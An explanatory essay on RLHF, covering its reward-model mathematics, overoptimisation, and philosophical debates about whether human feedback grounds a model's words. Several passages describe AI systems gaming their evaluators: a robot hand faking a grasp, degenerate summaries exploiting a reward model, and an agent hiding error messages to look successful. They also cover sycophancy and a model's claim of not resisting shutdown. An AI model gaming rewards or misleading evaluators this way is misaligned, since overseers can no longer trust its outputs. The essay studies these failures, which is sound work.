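# Does Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Reward Meaning or Only Its Appearance?

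## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system, usually a language model, to produce outputs that people approve of. People compare the system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the idea up to modern neural networks, using Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI then applied it to text, which led to the models behind ChatGPT. The method suits tasks that are hard to specify but easier to judge. For example, most people can tell which of two explanations they like better, even though nobody has a formula for a good one.

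People like a text partly for its substance, meaning what it ought to deliver, such as a true claim, a sound argument, a working program or useful advice. They also like it partly for its form, meaning observable features such as wording, length, layout, tone and expressed confidence. The two often go together, so readers use form as a guide to substance. The worry is that RLHF may reward form when the substance is missing. Following a single question through the whole procedure shows where that could happen.

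### One question, two answers

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. One of the paper's examples of InstructGPT's simple mistakes is its reply to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The reply (answer A) opens with the claim that nobody can predict the outcome accurately, lists factors such as the density of the ball and its distance from the target, and only then mentions that the pumpkin might break. The paper also prints a reply from the original GPT-3 (answer B), in which the cannonball bounces off because pumpkins are strong magnets. Neither answer is good. As the researchers point out, the pumpkin would very likely explode.

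In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a huge body of text, mostly from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This objective favors likely continuations, whether or not they are helpful or true replies to a question. The magnet story is one of many continuations that a pretrained model can produce.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors write good replies to a set of prompts, about 13,000 for InstructGPT, and the model trains on these demonstrations. It then tends to answer questions, where before it might have continued with more questions. The result is the starting policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. Suppose A and B are both still fairly probable under it.

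OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors then ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. The two published answers came from different models, so this comparison is hypothetical, but suppose one of these labelers sees A and B and prefers A. She may have noticed that pumpkins are not magnets, in which case she rewarded substance, or she may have liked the careful, expert-sounding tone. Either way, the reward model receives only the fact that A beat B on this prompt, not her reason.

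The data are also noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and to save money OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. Another labeler would have reversed many of the choices, and the dataset seldom shows which ones.

### Turning choices into scores

The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and gives out one number, r. To fit that number to people's choices, developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

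P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

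Training then minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. For the pumpkin pair, this loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when A leads by 2, and 2.13 when B leads by 2. Each update raises A's score relative to B's, and the change is largest where the prediction was most wrong. Features that A shares with other winning answers tend to gain score too.

Only the differences between scores affect the predicted choices. Adding ten points to every answer would leave those choices unchanged, so no score inherently means "correct" or "good enough", and a comparison between two bad answers still produces a winner. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero.

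RLHF's central assumption is that a single scalar score can represent quality. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says this score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes how preferences can form cycles when different attributes decide different comparisons. People might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity, and C to A for warmth, and no assignment of single scores can reproduce those preferences. Annotators also differ, and pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover what each group wants.

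One alternative to a scalar reward is to estimate the probability of each preference directly, as in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024). This may help with cyclic preferences, where raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It does little to prevent training from rewarding form over meaning, because raters can consistently prefer confident nonsense.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the more relevant assumption, which is that every answer has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with some bias, and the differences in bias are independent random draws from a logistic distribution. Random bias averages out over many comparisons, but shared bias remains. If an annotator's impression of an answer is u + b, where u is its real quality and b is a bonus that most annotators give to, say, a cautious tone, the reward model learns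 u + b. Collecting more comparisons from the same people only makes it learn u + b more precisely. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but that accounts for lapses in attention and doesn't correct shared biases.

In the last stage the reward model takes over from the people. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in the OpenAI work) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy:

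R(A) = r(A) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A))

Here π₀(A) is the probability of answer A under the starting policy, π(A) is its probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the best possible policy under such a penalty, which makes each answer's probability proportional to π₀(A)·e^(r(A)/β). So if A and B began equally likely, A scores 2 points higher and β is 1, the best possible policy produces A about 7.4 times as often as B. Real training only approximates this, and determining how much a smaller penalty magnifies a flaw in the score requires a formal argument.

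Training makes the sensible answer, that the pumpkin explodes, more likely relative to A only if the reward model ranks it higher, and it may not. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that the labelers therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

### Three rewards and the gaps between them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards that the phrase "optimises for human approval" conflates. The true reward is what developers want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which costs too much to do at scale. The human reward is the rating evaluators give in practice, typically working alone and in a hurry. The training reward is the automatic stand-in that the algorithm maximises, usually the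 reward model's score.

The true reward and the human reward can differ, as they did in a robot grasping task described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about work by Christiano and colleagues. People judged the robot's attempts to grasp an object on a screen, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that they saw the scene from a single viewpoint. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the evaluators approved. A more accurate reward model would not have helped, because the score already matched what people thought they saw. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

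Developers can also create this gap through their instructions to labelers. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, but in the final evaluations they asked labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, because those were what they really cared about.

The human reward and the training reward can also diverge. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised several policies to different degrees against an early reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The heavily optimised summary of a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to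 take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a plea that includes swearing. Nearly the same phrases appear in summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a stingy roommate. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the training reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The summaries did still keep the rough gist of the posts.

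Anyone who reads a few of those summaries can see that something has gone wrong, but the people evaluating the robot hand looked at it and were still misled. Wen and colleagues emphasise this difference, I think rightly, because it matters for developers. People can reject an output they recognise as bad, but a developer who spot-checks convincing errors can make the same mistake as the evaluators.

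### What "form without meaning" could mean

This description covers two complaints about language models. One is that they lack grounding, a connection between words or internal states and the things they are about. According to this complaint, the model's word "pumpkin" has no connection to pumpkins, however good its sentences are. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on text alone cannot supply that connection. The other complaint is that models produce outputs that look right but are wrong.

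Someone can give a right answer without understanding it, as when she copies a correct proof in a language she cannot read, and a dishonest salesman can say false things while knowing what his words refer to. Most experiments on RLHF test only whether outputs look right but are wrong. Researchers can test this with human evaluators and an answer key or a set of unit tests, but they have no agreed test of that kind for grounding. Evidence that a model misleads its evaluators therefore leaves open whether its words are about anything.

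The claim that RLHF rewards appearance also has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, RLHF rewards form as well as substance, so the better presented of two equally correct answers tends to score higher. An experimenter can test this by varying the form of an answer while keeping its substance fixed. In the strong version, RLHF rewards only form, so replacing a right answer with a wrong one in the same style would not change the score. Testing this requires varying the substance while keeping the form fixed.

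Stiennon and colleagues ran a check close to that reverse test. They switched the roles of the people in human-written summaries, which made the summaries false but kept the style and most of the words. Their smaller reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the larger one did so 97.2% of the time. Because the scores were sensitive to who did what to whom, the strong version looks false, at least for short summaries.

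The same study gives more support to the weak version. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries. When the improved version was also shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the larger reward model. The reward model was biased toward longer summaries beyond what human judgements supported.

Ordinary preference data rarely separate form and substance this cleanly. In a small example from Lambert, an annotator is given two replies, "Paris" and a longer one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower, and picks the longer one. The annotator may have valued the extra information or just the extra length. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* shows the same problem on a larger scale. Its model learned to build summaries mostly by copying whole sentences, and labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the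 time. Copying is a trivial trick, but copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model, 26 from the copying model were accurate, against 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The labelers may have been rewarding accuracy or just text that was easy to check, and the win rate is consistent with both.

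## Whether human feedback can tie a model's words to the world

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument was about models that learn from text alone. RLHF also trains a model on people's judgments of what it wrote, and some philosophers think this can connect the model's words to things outside language. Whether this is possible depends largely on what people base those judgments on.

### The octopus and the telegraph

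Bender and Koller use "form" for whatever is observable in language, such as marks on a page. They use "meaning" for the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which usually concerns something outside language. For example, a person who asks for the salt intends to get the salt itself. Pretraining data contain expressions but not intents, so they argue that a system that only learns to predict expressions cannot learn the relation between the two. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 about learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters.

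In Bender and Koller's illustration, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen life on the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers the castaways itself.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away once a castaway asked about something it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt this, because language models now often answer such questions plausibly. They retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never catch, because no question would expose it. Its messages still seem to mean nothing in themselves. The castaway supplies the meaning herself, because people who send English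 messages normally mean something by them and she assumes that this sender does too.

Now suppose that the castaway marks each message good or bad, and the octopus changes its habits to earn more good marks. The octopus still receives only signals. But if she builds the catapult before marking the instructions, her mark depends partly on how coconuts fly. If she only reads the instructions, her mark depends on what she already believes about catapults and on how well the octopus writes. RLHF raters normally judge answers this second way, by reading them without testing them.

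Strictly speaking, ratings take RLHF outside Bender and Koller's argument. They thought it hopeless to reconstruct intents from form without "a means of hypothesizing and testing the underlying communicative intents", but they accepted that other kinds of data could help to the extent that they carry those intents. If the castaway marks the octopus's messages good or bad, the octopus has something to test them against, but the test is weak and the mark doesn't show what the castaway was judging.

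### How training could give internal states a subject

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human ratings can be enough to tie a model's words to the world. They distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it stands for, from other relations also called grounding. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, for example, only connects one representation to another and does not explain what makes the image about dogs. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind.

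The peer-reviewed version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it has no function, so it can't misrepresent anything. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed to perform its function. On this account, this possibility of error makes the neuron's activity a representation of edges.

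Language models meet the information condition indirectly, because the people who write their training text deal with the world and their writing reflects it. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet they can still talk about it. One could object that such a person has already connected words like "metal" and "heavy" to things she has handled, whereas a model has no such starting vocabulary. In a blog post about the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on other people's contact with the world is a substantial difference from the biological case, but they don't consider it decisive.

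The condition about function is harder to meet. Pretraining checks the model's predictions only against the text. Preference training can change that standard. In one example, raters compare pairs of answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the truer answers more likely, and so preserves the internal states that help produce them. Those states help because they carry information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function.

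Suppose, in the pumpkin example, that some state inside the model varies with whether an object shatters or bends, and that this helps the model answer that a cannonball would make the pumpkin burst. If raters reward that answer, training strengthens the state's influence, and the state acquires the function of tracking fragility. If it later misfires and the model writes that a pumpkin would survive, the state would still represent fragility. Similarly, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, and Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the reaction still represents predators.

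By the same reasoning, a robot body is not enough to ground a language model. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. SayCan's developers did not train the model on the robot's successes and failures, so connecting it to the robot gave its states no new function.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière claimed fairly directly that RLHF gives a model the function of producing factually correct statements. In a 2025 revision, they say the argument holds only to the extent that raters apply factual accuracy as an explicit criterion, and a footnote restricts it to the domains where training emphasised accuracy. Developers don't always fully meet this condition. InstructGPT's labelers, for example, had instructions to put helpfulness first when ranking answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that helpfulness also depends on the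 world, since advice only helps if it works. That is true, but a rater who hasn't tried the advice can only judge whether it sounds helpful.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the blog post, worries that the conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune a PID controller, which can hold an oven at a set temperature, until its internal states guide it to success. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a device represents temperature, because they claim only that a model's states are about things, and explicitly do not claim that the model understands anything.

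### What the frog was selected to catch

Any theory that derives content from selection faces an old problem about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its view. In a pond these are mostly flies, and catching them kept the frog's ancestors alive. But the frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it. This is a mistake if the state in the frog's brain means "fly", but not if it means "small dark moving thing". The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection can't determine which of these the state means, because in the frog's natural surroundings a tendency to snap at flies was also a tendency to snap at small dark moving things.

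Other philosophers have tried to decide what the frog's response represents. Ruth Millikan argues that it represents food, because the response helps the frog only when its target is food. Karen Neander argues that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's detector is built to respond to those features. Fred Dretske suggested that content becomes more definite in animals that can recognise the same thing in several ways and learn new ones, since no single cue then explains their behaviour.

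Now replace "fly" with "true" and "small dark moving thing" with "looks true to the rater". Appearance has a better claim here than it has in the pond. A pellet doesn't feed a frog, however much it resembles a fly, but a false answer that convinces the rater earns everything a true one would have earned. Truth affects the choice only through the impression it makes:

P(preferred | impression, true) = P(preferred | impression, false)

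"Impression" here covers everything the rater takes in, including the result of any check she makes. A closer parallel to RLHF would be a captive frog whose keeper feeds it whenever it snaps at something she takes for a fly. If she can't tell flies from pellets, snapping at pellets gets the frog fed just as reliably. Even for Millikan's question, flies are no longer clearly the answer, because the frog now needs its keeper to believe it snapped at a fly in order to eat.

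Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoids this problem by stipulating that raters rank answers by truth alone. Real raters miss errors, so they can rank a false answer highly because it looks true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the developers' purpose determines the model's function. A smoke alarm's function is to detect fires, even if it mostly detects burnt toast, because its makers built it for that, and they allow that design choices may count as a kind of selection. But they want a model's states to have meaning independently of anyone's interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with a function that comes from the developers' intentions. They might answer that once people have given a state its meaning, it can keep that meaning without them. Even so, training adjusts the model according to the ratings it receives, and the developers' intentions affect it only as far as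 the ratings reflect them.

A better reply is that raters know a great deal. A rater who knows that pumpkins aren't magnets will reject the magnet story, and a model that has to please her on such questions benefits from tracking what pumpkins are like. Truth and the appearance of truth coincide here because her beliefs depend on what pumpkins are like. This fits the low scores that Stiennon and colleagues' reward models gave to summaries with swapped roles. The reply is weaker for questions that raters can't judge, such as a subtle point of tax law, where the model may do just as well by tracking what an expert answer sounds like. So the restriction in Coelho Mollo and Millière's footnote probably needs to be tighter, because emphasising accuracy in some domain isn't enough if the raters can't recognise it.

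Alternatively, they could accept that some of the model's states are about appearances. A state that survives training because it tracks what convinces people is still about people's opinions, which are outside the text. In their blog post, they take seriously the possibility that a model's contents are "alien", meaning that the model tracks features that matter for prediction, reward or control but don't match how people divide up the world. RLHF would then ground the model's states, but not necessarily in the things its sentences mention.

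Dretske's suggestion points to a practical remedy, which is to make a model satisfy raters with different blind spots, as well as unit tests and known answers. No single way of looking right will then explain its success, so being right becomes the better explanation. Adding raters who share the same blind spot wouldn't help.

### Trees and what people call trees

A similar gap arises in pretraining, before anyone rates the model's outputs. A model that predicts what people write about trees benefits from learning how people decide that something is a tree. People fooled by a good plastic tree will write "tree", so a model that uses their fallible procedure will predict their words better than one whose concept of a tree excludes plastic ones.

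People who write "tree" intend to talk about real trees, and they would withdraw the word if a closer look or more botany showed them they were wrong. But they usually write before doing either, so what they would say once corrected doesn't reliably predict what they write next. Telling the model "I mean an actual tree" doesn't solve the problem, because the model also has to interpret "actual", which it learned from the same writers.

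A capable model might still develop the concept of a real tree if that concept helps it predict other things about the world. RLHF would then have to reward the model for using that concept instead of the human procedure, and ratings can do this only where raters notice the difference. This hardly matters for ordinary trees, but it matters more when a model has information that its raters lack, because the answer they would approve of may not be the one that information best supports.

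Raters can also mistake a statement about an event for the event itself. *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments* (Wentworth, 2023) discusses an exchange in which a user tells an AI that he needs to shut it down to adjust its goals, and the model replies that it won't resist. An imagined opponent takes this as evidence of corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth points out that nobody tried to switch anything off. A real attempt would involve pressing a reset button or ending the process on the server, and the model's reply to a typed message isn't a response to either.

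He accepts that a better experiment could provide evidence. Researchers could take a program that turns a language model's plans into actions, add a note to its observations saying that the user is shutting it down, and see what plan it forms and carries out. The words would then have consequences outside the conversation. In ordinary RLHF, a rater who approves of "I will not resist" rewards only the sentence. No shutdown takes place, so the model's behavior during one can't affect the reward.

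Words are still evidence. A reader who reviewed Wentworth's post remarked that a sensible diary says "Met John. Chemist" without noting that John only claimed to be one. That works because people who introduce themselves as chemists usually are. Training that rewards claims whether or not they are true weakens this connection between claims and facts.

### Meaning without a speaker

One can hold that a model's outputs have meaning whether or not its internal states are about anything. A notice that reads "bridge closed" means that the bridge is closed, even if a faulty machine printed it and nobody intended to say so. On this view, English sentences mean what they do because of how English speakers use them, and a chatbot's sentences have those meanings without any intention on its part.

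The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave related support for this in the 1970s. He said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference and he was using their word. A chatbot's words might get their reference from other speakers in the same way. One worry is that this is too loose a standard for meaning, since ants that happened to trace "elm" in the sand would not have referred to a tree. But a model's output, unlike the ants' path, depends heavily on how people use the word.

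Bender and Koller could accept much of this, because they distinguish a sentence's conventional meaning from what a speaker intends to communicate with it. They can agree that the chatbot's sentence has a meaning in English and still deny that the chatbot meant anything by it. The two sides then disagree more about whether the chatbot communicates than about what its sentence means. If someone asks whether a medicine is safe, the conventional meaning of the answer is enough for it to be true or false.

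### What experiments could settle

These views disagree about whether RLHF rewards meaning. If Bender and Koller are right about form, and ratings carry too little information about intentions to change the octopus's position, RLHF makes the model's messages more satisfying to readers who supply the meaning themselves. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, RLHF can help to create meaning, though what the model's states are about depends on what the raters can detect. If public usage is enough for meaning, the outputs were meaningful before any feedback, and RLHF only changes which meaningful sentences the model produces. On this last view, the claim that pumpkins are strong magnets is false but still meaningful.

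Testing a model's outputs can't show which of these views is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a "swamp" model, whose randomly chosen parameters happen to match those of a trained model exactly. Both models would give the same answers with the same probabilities, but on their account only the trained one would have grounded states, because only it has the required history. Inspecting the parameters wouldn't reveal the difference either, since they are identical.

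Researchers can investigate parts of the account, though. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT to predict moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Nanda and colleagues then found that its internal states recorded whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held an opponent's. When they changed the record for a square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which showed that the model used this information. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this as tentative evidence that pretraining alone can ground some states, at least in domains as strictly regular as a game.

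A comparable experiment on RLHF would use claims for which truth and plausibility differ, such as common misconceptions and surprising facts. Researchers could look for internal states that vary with truth or with plausibility, alter them to see which influence the answers, and compare the model before and after preference training. They could also train two copies of a model on the same questions, giving the correct answers to only one copy's raters. If only the copy with uninformed raters became more persuasive without becoming more accurate, that would be good evidence that its training had favoured the appearance of truth. Philosophers could still disagree about whether the resulting states represent truth, plausibility or something else, as they disagree about the frog even after agreeing on everything it does.

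## The formal argument that optimising for approval can favour form

If raters like polished answers, how much polish will training add, and will the answers stay as accurate? The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" (reposted in Willison, 2024), meaning that it scores answers by how good they are likely to look to raters rather than by whether they solve the problem. He added that developers can't run RLHF for too long, because the model quickly learns to game the score. Mathematically, both remarks hold under some conditions but not others.

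### From scores to probabilities

Averaged over the answers to a single prompt x, the penalised score that RLHF maximises is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here E is the average over the answers y that the policy π produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as the policy favours answers that the starting policy π₀ rarely gave. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

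Written out in full, the best possible policy under this penalty is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes, is short. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

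For any two answers, the formula implies

π*(A)/π*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

The relative probability of two answers therefore changes exponentially with their score gap divided by β, so small differences in score can become large differences in probability. With β at 1, an answer that scores 0.2 higher than its rival becomes 1.2 times as likely relative to it. With β at 0.25 the factor is 2.2, and with β at 0.1 it is 7.4. For a gap of 1.0, the factors are about 2.7, 55 and 22,000.

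*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula differently, as a Bayesian update. The starting policy is a prior belief about which answers are good, and the reward is evidence that updates it. If raters give high scores to polished answers, polish counts as strong evidence that an answer is good, even when the answer is bad.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of a model's answers are correct at the start, that polish earns a reward of 1.0, and that β is 0.25. Each answer is correct or wrong and polished or plain, so there are four kinds.

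Suppose first that 20% of answers are polished, regardless of correctness, and that correctness adds 0.2 to the reward. Polish then multiplies an answer's weight by e⁴, or about 55, and correctness multiplies it by e^0.8, or about 2.2. Polished correct answers rise from 12% to 72% of all answers, while plain wrong answers fall from 32% to under 2%. The table shows the resulting accuracy and two variations in which correctness adds nothing to the reward.

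| Which answers start out polished | Reward for correctness | Accuracy | Polished wrong answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of correct and 20% of wrong | 0.2 | 60% → 77% | 8% → 21% |
| 20% of correct and 20% of wrong | 0 | 60% → 60% | 8% → 37% |
| 10% of correct and 35% of wrong | 0 | 60% → 33% | 14% → 65% |

In the first row, training reduces the number of wrong answers. But 93% of the remaining errors are polished, up from 20%, so a reader who spots mistakes by their lack of polish will now miss nearly all of them. In the second row, accuracy stays the same, but the errors look better. In the third row, accuracy falls by almost half. Training didn't reward answers for being wrong, but it selected for polish, which was more common among wrong answers.

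The example only shows what follows if wrong answers start out more polished than correct ones. This could be the case, since an honest answer to a hard question may be hesitant and untidy, while a made-up one can be as smooth as the writer likes.

The same arithmetic works for any trait. Optimisation multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the average of exp(r/β) among correct answers divided by the average among wrong ones. In the last row these averages are 6.4 and 19.8, so the odds fall to about a third of what they were. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar comparison for answers to users who hold a mistaken belief. For each prompt, it compares the average reward of 64 generated answers that endorse the mistake with that of 64 that correct it. For a significant portion of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average reward.

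A plain average can still understate the problem, because exponential averages depend heavily on the few answers with the highest scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a starting probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of only 2% and an acceptability of 0.4, but a spurious bonus gives it the highest reward. In samples from the starting model, reward and acceptability go together, so a developer who checked the reward model on those samples would find it informative. Strong optimisation nevertheless moves probability toward the third output.

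### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The worked example assumes that raters reward polish. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, instead assume a rater who cares only about what actually happened but can't see all of it. She forms a belief about the events behind what she observes, and scores the observation by how good she expects those events to be. Someone judging an answer about a text she doesn't have in front of her is in much the same position.

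Write G for the true value of a course of events and G_obs for the value the evaluator expects after seeing her part of it. Lang and colleagues show that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, learns G_obs and trains the policy to maximise it. They define two errors:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the evaluator. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but is actually worse. In overjustification, the policy sacrifices actual performance to make its good work visible.

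Their main theorem compares the policy that is truly best with the one that looks best. If neither is also best by the other standard, the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises the average of G_obs and lowers the average of G, so the average of G_obs − G goes up. Since G_obs − G equals E⁺ − E⁻, overestimation must have risen, underestimation must have fallen, or both.

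Two toy examples illustrate these failures. In the first, an AI agent has to install Nvidia drivers and a software package called CUDA, and the evaluator sees only the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failed attempt. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she prefers an empty log to an error message, and RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. In the second, the agent installs NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. An evaluator who suspects that the agent skipped the job will reward it for printing a long, detailed log, even though she would rather not have to look at one. Telling evaluators to be more suspicious therefore isn't a complete remedy, because suspicion discourages the agent from hiding errors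 but encourages it to make a show of thoroughness.

The definitions also fit the worked example. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and an evaluator accepts every polished answer and rejects every plain one. Average overestimation is then the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and average underestimation is the share that are right but rejected. When wrong answers start out more polished than correct ones, training raises overestimation from 14% to 65% and lowers underestimation from 54% to 5%, while accuracy falls. The trained policy therefore shows both failures relative to the starting policy.

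The theorem assumes one evaluator with fixed values, who chooses between observations according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't choose this way, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. The theorem also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the comparison data are unlimited, that training finds the exact optimum, and that the evaluator doesn't know which policy she is judging. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, she could correct for what she can't see, and the policy that looked best to her would be the best one.

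The theorem doesn't give the size of either failure, which could be tiny. It also doesn't require any intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues use "deception" to mean systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than truth, and a policy can do that without representing anybody's beliefs. The theorem applies only when the evaluator's observations are incomplete. An evaluator who sees the whole answer but lacks the time or knowledge to assess it is a similar case, though the proof doesn't strictly cover it.

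If developers knew what evaluators believe when they see each observation, they could account for those beliefs in training. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in four settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three settings, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The remaining failure comes from missing information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers cannot learn how the evaluator would value the difference, however many comparisons they collect.

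### Why approval itself can fall

In both arguments so far, the trained policy becomes steadily better at pleasing its evaluators. In real training, further optimisation can also make people like the outputs less, as with the Reddit summaries that improved under light optimisation and then got worse. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they optimised for ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, but preference peaked sooner and at a lower level.

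This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Researchers call the declining part of the curve *overoptimisation*. Tracing it in detail takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

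They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the setup. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the selected answers are worse than the starting policy's. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000 and confirmed its predictions for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, because the policy followed the same curve but didn't go as far along it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

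Best-of-n also shows that the worked example needs little optimisation. When wrong answers start out more polished, drawing nine answers and keeping a polished one whenever there is one gives an accuracy of about 35%.

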